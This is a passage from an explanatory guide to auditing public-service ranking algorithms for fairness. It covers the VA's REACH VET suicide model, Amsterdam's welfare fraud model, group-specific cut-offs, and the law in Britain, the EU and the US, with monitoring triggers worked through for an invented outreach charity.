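The order of the checks matters because an early fault can make later tests misleading. For example, scores can look calibrated against a bad label, as the US hospital model's cost predictions did. However, the first fault an auditor finds is not always the largest, and an agency can make an easy fix, such as changing search hours, before the other checks are finished.

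Several causes can produce the same gap, so it helps to change one thing at a time. If the invented charity suspects that the model finds a smaller share of the women in need because their files are shorter, it could delete entries from the men's files until they are as short as the women's and rerun the model. If men's recall fell from 34.3% to 24%, short files would seem to explain about 10 of the 14.3 points between men and women. This estimate assumes that the deleted entries resemble the ones missing from the women's files.

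### When a gap reflects real differences in need

A gap in selection rates needs no correction if it only reflects a difference in need. A gap in recall is harder to dismiss, although a lower base rate can also cause one.

Before accepting that a difference in need explains the gap in recall, an auditor should confirm that the scores are calibrated for both groups and that better records or predictors would not raise recall for the group where it is lower. The evidence that need differs should also come from outside the agency's own files. Even then, the agency has to decide whether a woman in need should have a worse chance of a visit because need is less common among women.

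### The REACH VET dispute

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has faced this question with REACH VET, its suicide-prevention model. Since 2017, the model has scored patients' health records every month and listed the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each medical facility, a total of more than 6,000 people. A coordinator alerts each listed veteran's clinician, who reviews their care and contacts them. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) describes how researchers cut the model from 381 variables to 61.

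In 2024 the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the US Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide prevention model favoured white men. Its investigation, published in The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. The model also left out intimate partner violence and military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service). When the department asks, about 1 in 3 women and 1 in 50 men report such trauma.

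Matthew Miller, the department's head of suicide prevention, replied that the department had considered sexual trauma but that other variables predicted suicide better. Being a man, especially a white man, was more predictive than the clinical factors known to affect women. Divorce and widowhood predicted suicide among men but not among women. The Markup acknowledges that male veterans have a higher suicide rate, but the women's rate rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, four times the men's increase.

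Even if Miller's reply is correct, the model could still serve women badly. The researchers chose the variables by penalised regression, which keeps a variable only if it improves predictions enough across the whole dataset. Suppose women account for 5% of the suicides in the data. Even a variable that predicted all of their deaths could help with only one death in 20, so a modest predictor of men's deaths might improve overall predictions more. The department itself warned against assuming that excluded variables do not predict suicide, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. The useful test would be to run the model with and without sexual trauma as a variable, keep the list the same length, and compare how many at-risk women each version finds.

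#### Why the make-up of the list settles nothing

The department refused to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it flagged. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) had already published some figures in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. They counted 40,816 veterans who entered the top 0.1% between March 2017 and December 2018, and 7% of them were women.

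Women now make up about 9% of the people the department's health system serves. If their share was the same then, the list slightly under-represented them relative to that population. But if their suicide rate was less than about three quarters of the men's, they accounted for less than 7% of suicides and were over-represented by that measure. Neither comparison shows whether the model picked the right women.

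A study of another group shows that the make-up of a list can reveal little. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recalculated the model's scores for five months of 2018. They compared all patients to "legal-involved" veterans, who had recently used the department's services for people in contact with police, courts or prisons.

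| | All patients | Legal-involved veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the list | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Suicides per 100,000 people per month | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Recall for suicides | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Precision for suicides | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Recall for suicides and attempts | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Precision for suicides and attempts | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Legal-involved veterans were 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of the list. The model's recall for them was much higher than for patients in general, but it still missed 82.4% of their suicides, which their share of the list alone would not show. The model has no variable for legal involvement, so these veterans presumably reach the list through related records, such as homelessness or past suicide attempts.

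The recall figure for their suicides is based on only about 17 deaths, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 43%. Comparing men and women would also be difficult, because the list contains only three or four people a month who go on to die by suicide within 30 days, and an auditor would need years of data. Suicide attempts are far more common, so an audit by sex could start with them.

#### What version 2.0 changed

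McCarthy writes in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that the department began using a new version in June 2025. That version added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and removed race and ethnicity, according to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*.

The trauma variable should raise more women's scores than men's, but only if the women have told the department about the trauma. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced such trauma, twice the share who report it to their provider. About half of the affected women may therefore get no increase in their scores, and some could lose places to women who did disclose.

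Removing a characteristic from a model can widen a gap or narrow it. Suppose the charity's cut-off is a score of 25%, and its cases without a shelter record include equal numbers of men and women. Among these cases, 30% of the women and 10% of the men are in need. A model that uses each person's sex scores the women at 30%, and they get places. Without that input, the model scores everyone at 20%, so the women lose their places and women's recall falls. If the percentages were the other way round, the men would lose their places instead. That could narrow a gap in the men's favour without identifying any more women among these cases.

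If being white raised scores in the old REACH VET model, as Miller's account implies, removing race should move other veterans up relative to white veterans with the same medical history. The change may be small, however, because other variables can carry some of the same information. The new version uses 650 predictors, some of which describe the area where a veteran lives, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, which summarises a 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health*. A person's neighbourhood can partly reveal their race.

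The summary says that the new model performs equitably across demographic groups, but it does not define equitable or give figures for any group. The definition matters because a model can have equal *risk concentration* across groups and still have unequal recall. Risk concentration is how many times higher the suicide rate is among flagged patients than among all patients. The department has often judged the model by this measure, and GAO lists a departmental study, under way in 2022, that would compare it by age, sex and race. A group's recall equals its risk concentration multiplied by its selection rate. If flagged men and flagged women both had 30 times the average risk for their sex, but the model flagged 0.10% of men and 0.05% of women, recall would be 3% for men and 1.5% for women.

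The choice of label can also affect fairness. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model trained on firearm suicides with one trained on all suicides. The firearm model was fairer by sex and by race or ethnicity at every cut-off, but at the highest cut-off it was worse than the all-suicide model at predicting firearm suicides. A programme as selective as REACH VET might therefore have to choose between fairness and accuracy.

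#### What the programme achieved

McCarthy and colleagues estimated the programme's effects by comparing the change in flagged veterans' outcomes over time with the change among veterans just below the cut-off, and with the same two groups before the programme began. Flagged veterans became 8 percentage points more likely to receive a new safety plan, a written list of ways to cope in a crisis, and 5 points less likely to have a recorded suicide attempt. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. The researchers found no effect on deaths from suicide or from any cause.

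The estimated reduction in attempts is uncertain because it depends heavily on the method. Adjusting only for age and sex raised it from 2 points to 5. McCarthy also mentions "negative findings" on mortality from a later analysis, without saying whether this means no effect or more deaths. As NIMH's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* points out, the 2021 evaluation did not assess the programme's parts separately, so it can't show whether a better list would produce better outcomes.

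By September 2021, clinicians were trying to contact 99% of flagged veterans, and 89% of those attempts succeeded. The department should check whether women are more common among the 11% of attempts that failed, because adding variables to the model would not help women whom clinicians cannot reach. GAO lists a second study, under way in 2022, on whether the programme's effects differ by age, sex and race.

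### Group-specific cut-offs

If the scores are sound and many women in need score just below the cut-off, the agency can lower the cut-off for women and raise it for men. Suppose the charity removes the 120 lowest-ranked men from its list and adds the next 120 women. Half of those men are in need, so the number of men in need on the list falls from 480 to 420, and men's recall falls to 30%. The effect on women depends on how many of the added women are in need.

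| Precision among the 120 added women | Women found | Women's recall | Men's recall | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 168 | 28% | 30% | 588 |
| 50% | 180 | 30% | 30% | 600 |
| 60% | 192 | 32% | 30% | 612 |

At 50%, recall is equal and the charity still finds 600 people in need. At 40%, it finds 12 fewer, and women's recall remains slightly lower. Equalising recall at 40% would require moving about 140 places, and the charity would then find about 586 people. At 60%, the charity finds more people than before. This means the single cut-off excluded women who were more likely to be in need than the men it included, so the scores themselves need correcting.

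Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this method on four problems:

- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- housing safety inspections in San José, California
- support for students likely to drop out of school in El Salvador
- help for classroom fundraising appeals on the US website DonorsChoose.

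The cut-offs were set so that recall was equal in one period, then applied to a later one. All four settings started with a substantial gap. In Kansas, where the programme could reach 500 people, the chosen models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The new cut-offs made recall nearly equal for the two groups. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more. Average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

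An earlier case study, *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, 2020), also found that separate cut-offs lowered accuracy only slightly. It examined options for a Los Angeles programme that offers social services in place of ordinary sentences.

The loss of precision was small in these tests but may be larger elsewhere, because it depends on who ranks just above and just below the cutoff. A small percentage can also be a lot of people. One percentage point is 5 people on the Kansas list but 100 students on El Salvador's list of 10,000. In the first row of the table, the charity's precision would fall from 60% to 58.8%, slightly more than in any of the four tests.

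A man who loses his place might object that he scored 45%, while the woman who replaced him scored 40%. If the model underrates women, her true chance of being in need may be as high as his. If the scores are accurate, she is less likely to need help, and the charity must decide whether it is fairer to visit the people most likely to be in need or to give men and women in need the same overall chance of a visit.

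Errors in the outcome data also affect this method. If staff have referred only the most obvious cases among women, the records can show equal recall when the true rates differ, and cut-offs based on those records would change nothing. San José may have had a similar problem, since its inspectors could not visit every property each year. An agency must also know each person's group when it draws up the list, and the law may forbid using that information.

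### A correction that failed in live use

Amsterdam's experience shows why a correction that works on past data needs a live test. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Because being flagged led to an investigation, the city worried about people the model wrongly flagged, not people it missed.

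Smart Check used 15 variables, none of them a protected characteristic, but in a test on applications from 2021 and 2022, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the other applicants. After retraining, the gap almost disappeared. The city reported in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

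From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The city shelved the model that November.

The reason for the reversal is unclear. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while the old process flagged only about 7% of the real population. A low cut-off would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. A different mix of applicants or chance variation over three months might have contributed.

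In an earlier warning sign, reweighting by nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Amsterdam had tried to correct only the nationality gap. An outreach service that changes its cut-offs for women should also check the results by age, ethnicity and housing history. During a pilot, it should keep some cases under the old method. Amsterdam replaced its old process completely, so it could no longer compare the old and new methods.

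### What scarcity does to a corrected ranking

Even a successful correction leaves most people in need without a visit. With recall of 30% for both sexes, the charity misses 1,400 of the 2,000 people in need. A perfect model would still miss 1,000 because there are only 1,000 places.

Scarcity also makes relative gaps less stable. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict priority, which serves everyone in one category before starting the next, with fixed shares of places for each category. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, and a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each, the gap stays at 39 points but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. With fixed shares, everyone's chances change in proportion to the budget, so the ratio stays the same until some category has enough places for all its members.

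In one example, based on shelter data from a large North American city, the city can house 5% of its shelter population. If families have strict priority over single adults, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people get housing, because a larger share of refugees are in families. This makes refugees' chances 26% higher. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% cuts that advantage to 13%. But the 70:30 split is arbitrary, and selection rates don't account for need. If families have greater need, the policy intends some of the difference.

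Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that more accurate models make such gaps larger. In their model, the risks in two groups follow bell curves of equal width whose averages differ by Δ. The score's fidelity, ρ, runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure of risk. When places are scarce and the cut-off *t* is high, the ratio of the groups' selection rates grows roughly in proportion to

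exp(*t* × ρ × Δ).

In the simulation, Δ is 0.5. If the top 5% get places and the score is perfect, the model selects 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the other, a ratio of nearly 3. If the top half get places instead, the ratio is about 1.5. If only the top 5% get places but fidelity is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.7, because a noisier score selects more people from the lower-risk group.

The mathematics is sound, but a larger selection ratio is not necessarily unfair. A perfect score produces the largest ratio, and its list contains exactly the people at highest risk. If those are the people in need, recall is 100% for both groups. The larger ratio is a problem when the score measures something other than need. A more accurate prediction of healthcare costs, for example, could have excluded sick Black patients more consistently. Moon and colleagues accept that the effect can help or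 harm a group, depending on what the agency is allocating. They also tested it on child welfare and breast cancer data by adding random noise to existing scores, which shows what happens when a ranking gets worse, not what a better model would do.

They suggest that agencies report disparity ratios at several levels of capacity, and consider *banding*, in which everyone within a range of scores has equal priority and a lottery decides who is chosen. Banding can be a poor remedy. If the charity kept its top 500 cases and filled the other 500 places by lottery from those ranked 501 to 2,000, it would find about 567 people in need instead of 600. Men's recall would fall from 34.3% to 32.1% and women's from 20% to 19.6%, so the ratio would rise only from 0.58 to 0.61. Moving 120 places would close much more of the gap and, in the examples above, find at most 12 fewer people in need. A lottery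 may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as collecting outcomes for people the model ranks low.

### Reserved places, separate routes and more capacity

An agency can also reserve a fixed number of places for a group. Unlike cut-offs that equalise recall, this needs no outcome data, and staff can explain it easily. The number can become outdated when the caseload changes, so the agency should review it and release unused places.

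A program can reserve places for people affected by the cause of a gap, rather than for a demographic group. Allegheny County's rental-assistance model, for example, misses nearly everyone who becomes homeless for the first time. Reserving places for people with no history of homelessness would address that gap without requiring staff to know anyone's sex or race. The county would still need a way to choose among these people, since its model predicts poorly for them.

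REACH VET already uses a form of reserved places. Each facility lists the 0.1% of its own patients with the highest scores. This gives every facility some places, but some veterans at hospitals with sicker patients miss the list despite having higher scores than veterans listed elsewhere.

Changing the cut-off or reserving places does not help people whom the model never scores. Of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022, 49.6% had received neither health care nor benefits from the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive. Reaching veterans outside the system requires other routes, such as the Veterans Crisis Line and veterans' organisations. For rough sleepers, these might be women's centres and night-bus staff who can refer people directly. The agency should audit these routes too, because they can create their own gaps, as the Allegheny housing survey seems to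 have done.

Ronald Kessler, who helped design REACH VET, told Government Executive that a model applied only to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many veterans who die by suicide for the same money. The department would first need to know who gets admitted, because if women at risk go to hospital less often than men at risk, such a programme could save more lives overall and still widen the gap.

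The charity could close the gap without taking places from anyone by adding visits. To raise women's recall to the men's 34.3%, it would need to find 86 more women in need. If 40% of the added women are in need, that would take about 215 extra visits, or a team about a fifth larger. Doubling the team but keeping a single ranking would do less for equality, because the recall ratio would improve to 0.74 but the gap would stay at 14.3 points.

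### Withdrawing a model

An agency has good reason to withdraw a model if it performs worse for a group than the old process did and corrections fail, or if the agency cannot collect the data needed to check this. Amsterdam had a clear case for withdrawal because its model increased the number of investigations without making them more accurate, and its mistakes harmed the people it wrongly flagged.

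Withdrawing an outreach model can hurt the group that the withdrawal is meant to protect. With its old queue, the charity found only half as many women in need as it does with the model. It should therefore keep the model while it works on the gap, unless an audit of benefits or harms shows that the visits themselves leave women worse off.

REACH VET is a less certain case. The programme has no demonstrated effect on deaths, and the published figures do not show how well either version of the model works for women. But it seems to increase safety planning and may reduce suicide attempts, and GAO found that it identified veterans whom other methods had missed. Withdrawing it would remove that extra check, but if the model goes unexamined, women at risk could be left off the list for years. The department could keep the programme and publish both versions' recall for suicide attempts by sex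 and race, at the same list length.

An agency should decide before launch what result would make it stop using the model, who can order the stop, and how it will choose cases afterwards. If the ranking works well for people with long records and badly for everyone else, the agency can withdraw it only in part, with staff still using it for the first group and assessing the others in person.

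## Legal duties, independent access and repeated checks

The law can require an agency to check for unequal effects, and can also limit what data the agency may hold and what corrections it may make. Britain, the EU and the United States differ on all three points, and each leaves some questions about outreach unsettled.

### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free, so it covers charities as well as councils. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination*, under section 19, occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful only if the service can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

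"Visit the 1,000 highest-scoring cases" would be such a rule. A woman in need who was not visited could point to the invented charity's recall of 20% for women and 34.3% for men. She would not have to explain why the model ranks women lower, because the Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants need to show the disadvantage but not the reason for it. The charity could reply that its model finds twice as many women in need as the old queue did. That defence would be weak if the charity could move 120 places to women and still find 600 people in need, because it could then achieve the same aim in a less unequal way.

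If the charity moves those places by lowering the cut-off for women and raising it for men, some men lose a visit because of their sex, and a good motive is no defence to direct discrimination. Section 158 makes an exception for *positive action*, which lets a service take proportionate steps to help people who share a characteristic if it reasonably thinks that they suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or take part at a disproportionately low rate. An audit can supply the evidence for that belief. A separate cut-off would be easier to defend if the charity had first tried milder remedies, such as better records, and planned to drop it once the gap closed. The courts do not appear to have ruled on whether section 158 covers cut-offs in a ranking model.

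The rules are looser for some characteristics. Services may treat disabled people more favourably than non-disabled people, and they can try to justify direct age discrimination. Section 193 lets a charity restrict its benefits to people who share a characteristic, if its governing document says so and the restriction is proportionate or makes up for a disadvantage. A women's charity can therefore run a women-only list, but the section is little help to a charity that serves everyone and wants two cut-offs.

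#### The equality duty and the Bridges judgment

Public authorities must also meet the *public sector equality duty*. Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity in everything they do. Meeting the duty may involve treating some people more favourably, but section 149(6) does not permit conduct that the Act otherwise prohibits. The duty therefore gives councils a reason to look for gaps between demographic groups, but no extra power to set separate cut-offs for them.

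The leading case on software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition to pick out people on a watchlist as they passed a camera. The judges did not find that the software was biased. They found that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. They rejected four defences that an outreach agency might also try:

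- *Staff check every result.* People make mistakes too, and their checks did not tell the force whether the software was biased.
- *Our own figures show no bias.* An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, but nobody knew the race or sex of the people who had passed the camera without triggering one.
- *The supplier keeps its training data secret.* The judges thought this might be understandable, but a public authority cannot delegate its duty.
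- *This is only a trial.* If anything, an authority has more reason to gather information before or during a trial.

The officer's figures were precision rates. Of the alerts about men, 34% were correct, compared with 18% of those about women. These rates leave out people the system did not flag, just as an outreach agency does if it studies only its referrals. The agency can include those people more easily than the police, who deleted the data of nearly everyone who passed.

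The duty concerns process, not outcome, so a council that properly investigates a gap and keeps the model anyway may have met it. A person who missed out could still claim indirect discrimination. The Court of Appeal also accepted that the duty requires reasonable steps, not the impossible. It did not say which tests are enough, so it is unsettled whether a council must, for example, visit a random sample of unselected cases.

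The duty covers the public bodies listed in Schedule 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, and other organisations when they exercise public functions. It normally does not cover a charity that runs outreach with its own funds, but it may cover one that ranks cases under a council contract, depending on facts such as the charity's funding and whether it uses the council's statutory powers. The council is bound by the duty either way, so it should write audit rights into the contract.

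#### Holding ethnicity data in Britain

British data-protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use specially protected data to monitor equality between groups if they have a written policy and respect written objections. This permission does not cover decisions about a particular person. A charity could therefore calculate recall for each ethnic group, but it would need another legal basis to apply a different cut-off to each. Explicit consent would rarely work, because the team has not yet met most of the people on the list.

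*Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Hunt, Mammo and colleagues, 2023) describes a London tool that pools such data by linking outreach records, applications to councils for homelessness help and charities' case files. The data includes ethnicity, health, sexual orientation and immigration status. Councils and charities share legal responsibility for it, and each user sees only totals and the records it supplied. The tool doesn't rank anyone, and its stated aim is to improve services for groups, not to change an individual's support. A similar arrangement would let an auditor follow groups from one agency to the next without giving every agency everyone's file.

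### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires testing and documentation for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw it. It is unclear whether a system that ranks people for a visit counts.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give a system that sets priorities for limited home-care hours as an example of high-risk AI. A system that identifies people in need of preventive care is high-risk only if someone uses its output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. On this reading, a city's top *k* is probably high-risk, because it determines who gets a scarce service first. One could argue otherwise, because the home-care example concerns people who are already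 eligible, whereas an outreach visit may only invite someone to apply.

The Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July 2026, and even final guidelines would not bind the courts. A charity that ranks cases on its own initiative rather than for a public authority would be outside the category on either reading.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that launches a ranking model now and makes no significant change to its design could avoid these duties until 2030. It is not settled whether routine retraining counts as a significant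 change.

The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which already applies. It lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also replace names with codes, restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out, the change permits organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Developers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to examine their data for bias when the postponed rules apply.

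Two of the conditions make auditing harder. Article 4a forbids access by "other parties", and it is unclear whether this includes an outside auditor working for the agency. Until this is clear, the auditor could write the code, watch the agency run it and take away only the grouped counts. The deletion rule may also prevent an agency from repeating an old analysis, so the agency should keep the grouped counts and collect the sensitive data again for the next check.

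Article 4a allows "correction" as well as detection, but this may not extend to setting a different cut-off for each ethnic group. Doing so would mean using everyone's ethnicity month after month, which fits poorly with the article's deletion requirement, and the article does not override discrimination law. EU equality directives leave positive action largely to member states, so whether separate cut-offs are lawful may differ between, say, Spain and Germany.

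### The United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, as many homelessness services do. It does not cover sex. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated the statute as a ban on intentional discrimination only, and held that individuals cannot sue to enforce federal departments' regulations against unequal effects. That left enforcement of those regulations to the federal government.

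In April 2025 the president told federal departments by executive order to give low priority to enforcing rules on unequal effects, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its Title VI regulations. Other departments have their own regulations, so an agency's legal position can depend on which department funds it.

The Fair Housing Act gives more lasting protection, because the Supreme Court recognised claims about unequal effects under the statute itself in 2015. It also covers sex, disability and families with children. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed deleting its regulation on how to prove claims about unequal effects, but neither a department nor a president can repeal the statute. Whether the Act applies to a list of tenants to call about rental assistance is unsettled. State law may add duties, as it does in California.

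None of these changes stops an agency from measuring gaps, and the housing department has long required the homelessness services it funds to record race and ethnicity. But separate cut-offs by race would be very hard to defend. A public agency would need a compelling reason for them and would have to show that nothing less would work. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied the same test to a private university that received federal money. The test for separate cut-offs by sex is somewhat easier but still demanding.

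By contrast, the team behind Allegheny County's rental-assistance model compared candidate models partly by their recall for Black and white tenants. Each model would apply the same cut-off to everyone, but choosing between them this way takes race into account, and the law on this is unsettled. Reserving places for people with no history of homelessness would be legally safer.

### Who should audit, and what they need to see

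An agency's own analysts are best placed to check the figures each month, but they may be reluctant to report that their managers' project is failing. An outside auditor should therefore examine the system before launch and after any major change. Outside auditors also face pressure, since the agency often pays them and may hire them again. The contract can reduce this pressure if it lets the auditor choose the measures, fixes the fee in advance, and allows the agency to correct factual errors but not to block publication.

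Funders can also narrow an audit's scope. Funding conditions limited Galdón-Clavell's audit in Barcelona to bias and fairness, so it identified privacy and governance as potential risks but did not assess them. A published report should state such limits so that readers do not assume an unexamined risk was checked and ruled out.

| Access to | What the auditor should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Data | See every case, including those that staff or software removed before scoring |
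| Scores | Rerun the exact model version in use, with other cut-offs and labels |
| Logs | Draw records from the original system instead of receiving an extract |
| Staff | Interview caseworkers without their managers present |
| People passed over | Interview a random sample of them, independently of the agency |

Auditors can use their access only if the records exist. Barcelona Activa did not record which profiles its search platform left out, why analysts chose particular search terms or why they rejected a candidate. The supplier also kept its matching rules secret. After the Bridges judgment, a British council should be wary of buying software on those terms.

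People passed over for outreach are the hardest to reach and may know things that are not in any file. Thirty interviews are too few to measure a rate, but they could reveal that a phone number was wrong, that a person avoided uniformed staff or that nobody had explained the service. Interviewers should pay people for their time and tell them that their answers will not affect their chances of getting help. They should refer anyone in immediate danger to a service at once, even if this changes the sample.

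A regulator can obtain records that an agency would rather not share. The Omnibus lets national equality bodies go through the authorities that supervise AI systems to request documentation kept under the AI Act. This power is of limited use for outreach models outside the high-risk category, because the Act requires far less documentation for them.

### What New York City's hiring law achieved

A legal duty to audit can produce few public reports and few adverse findings. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and post a summary of it. Galdón-Clavell reports that Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) found that only 5% of covered employers had posted a report, and that 96% of the published audits listed passing ratios.

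The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is ignoring the law or has no tool that the law covers. The 96% is not reassuring, because employers with poor results had the most reason to withhold them or stop using the tool. A good ratio shows only that the tool selected or scored groups at similar rates, since the law does not require auditors to examine the wider hiring process.

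A law on outreach models could avoid these problems by requiring every agency to declare whether it uses a model to rank people, and by naming a regulator to check. It should require audit results to be published whether or not they show bias, and the results should cover who is referred and who receives services as well as who is on the model's list.

### Auditing the purpose as well as the errors

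New York's audits do not examine a tool's purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that such audits can lend technical authority to an unequal policy, a risk they call "bias laundering". They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. In outreach, an auditor might ask why a service predicts "person found" instead of need, or whether the money for the model would have paid for another outreach worker.

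The main objection is that regulators can enforce only what they can measure. An inspector can check whether a report exists and whether its recall figures are correct. Proving that a purpose is illegitimate is much harder, and an agency can answer open questions with well-written paragraphs that change nothing. Ragnedda and Ruiu's own main example, the US hospital model that predicted costs, partly supports this objection, since researchers exposed its fault by measuring patients' health.

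But somebody had to decide to measure health, and error rates can't settle whether a county should search arrest records to find people to help. Agencies can also make many questions about purpose checkable. An auditor can verify that a named official approved the label and recorded the alternatives, that the supplier's contract guarantees independent testing, and that people who challenge a decision reach someone with the power to change it. Bridges shows that courts can enforce a duty to investigate without deciding what the policy should be. Councillors or trustees should be accountable for the purpose, and the auditor should report whether they discussed it.

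### Monitoring with triggers fixed in advance

A single audit goes out of date, as the narrowing gap in Barcelona and the reversed bias in Amsterdam showed. An agency should write down in advance which results will make it act, because once the results are in, it can easily dismiss any bad one as chance.

Suppose the charity has corrected its model so that recall is 30% for both sexes, and now draws up a list every month. In a typical month its cases include 50 women and about 117 men in need. Even if nothing changes, women's monthly recall will usually vary by up to

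1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) = 0.127,

or about 13 percentage points either way. Pooling three months cuts this to about 7 points, and pooling a year to about 4. The table compares monthly and quarterly checks that would each raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

| Check | Women in need | Review if the model finds | Chance of noticing a fall in recall to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 50 | 8 or fewer | about 30% |
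| Quarterly | 150 | 33 or fewer | about 75% |

The quarterly check is much better at detecting a real fall, but the charity might wait three months for the result. It should therefore look each month at figures it knows immediately, such as each group's share of the caseload, selection rate and contact rate. The calculation is optimistic, because a real service has to estimate how many people in need it missed, and some labels take a year to record.

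If the charity checks ten groups four times a year, and each group has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each check, the charity has a better than even chance of at least one false alarm a year. Most triggers should therefore start a review instead of stopping the model. The limits below suit the invented charity, and another service would have to calculate its own.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
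| Women's quarterly recall is 22% or lower, or differs from men's by more than 9 points | Review within a month, starting with data errors |
| The same result occurs in two quarters running | Full re-audit |
| The share of cases with unknown sex doubles, or a group vanishes from the caseload | Immediate review, even if recall looks normal |
| Staff have been using incorrect scores | Suspend the model and recheck the affected cases |
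| A group's quarterly recall falls below the 10% that the old queue achieved | Suspend the model |
| Visits lead to serious harm, such as immigration enforcement | Suspend the visits concerned and investigate |
| The model gets a new version, label or data source, or capacity changes by more than a quarter | Full re-audit |

The limit for the gap is wider than the limit for women's recall because chance variation in both sexes' rates affects the gap. The charity should compare each quarter's recall with the 30% measured at the audit, not with the previous quarter's. Otherwise recall could fall by two points every quarter without ever setting off a trigger.

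Someone outside the team that runs the model should have the authority to suspend it. The first replacement should be the most recent version that passed an audit, since returning to the queue would cut men's recall to 10% as well. A group with only 20 people in need a year is too small for a numerical trigger, so experienced staff could review every case in that group that the model passed over.

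### What to publish

Some of the material for a public report may already exist. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for example, asks public bodies to describe a system's ownership, purpose, data and risks. An audit report should add the results, and enough detail for an outsider to challenge them:

- what selection leads to, which label the model predicts and which alternatives the agency rejected
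- the model version, the dates and the capacity
- who recorded each characteristic, and how many people are in the "unknown" group
- counts for each group at every stage from case to benefit, with recall, selection rates and confidence intervals
- the same measures for the process that the model replaced
- every comparison the auditor planned, including those that found nothing and those with too little data
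- who paid for the audit, what the auditor could not see and how the agency replied
- the triggers, the person responsible for acting on them, the date of the next check and how people can contest a decision.

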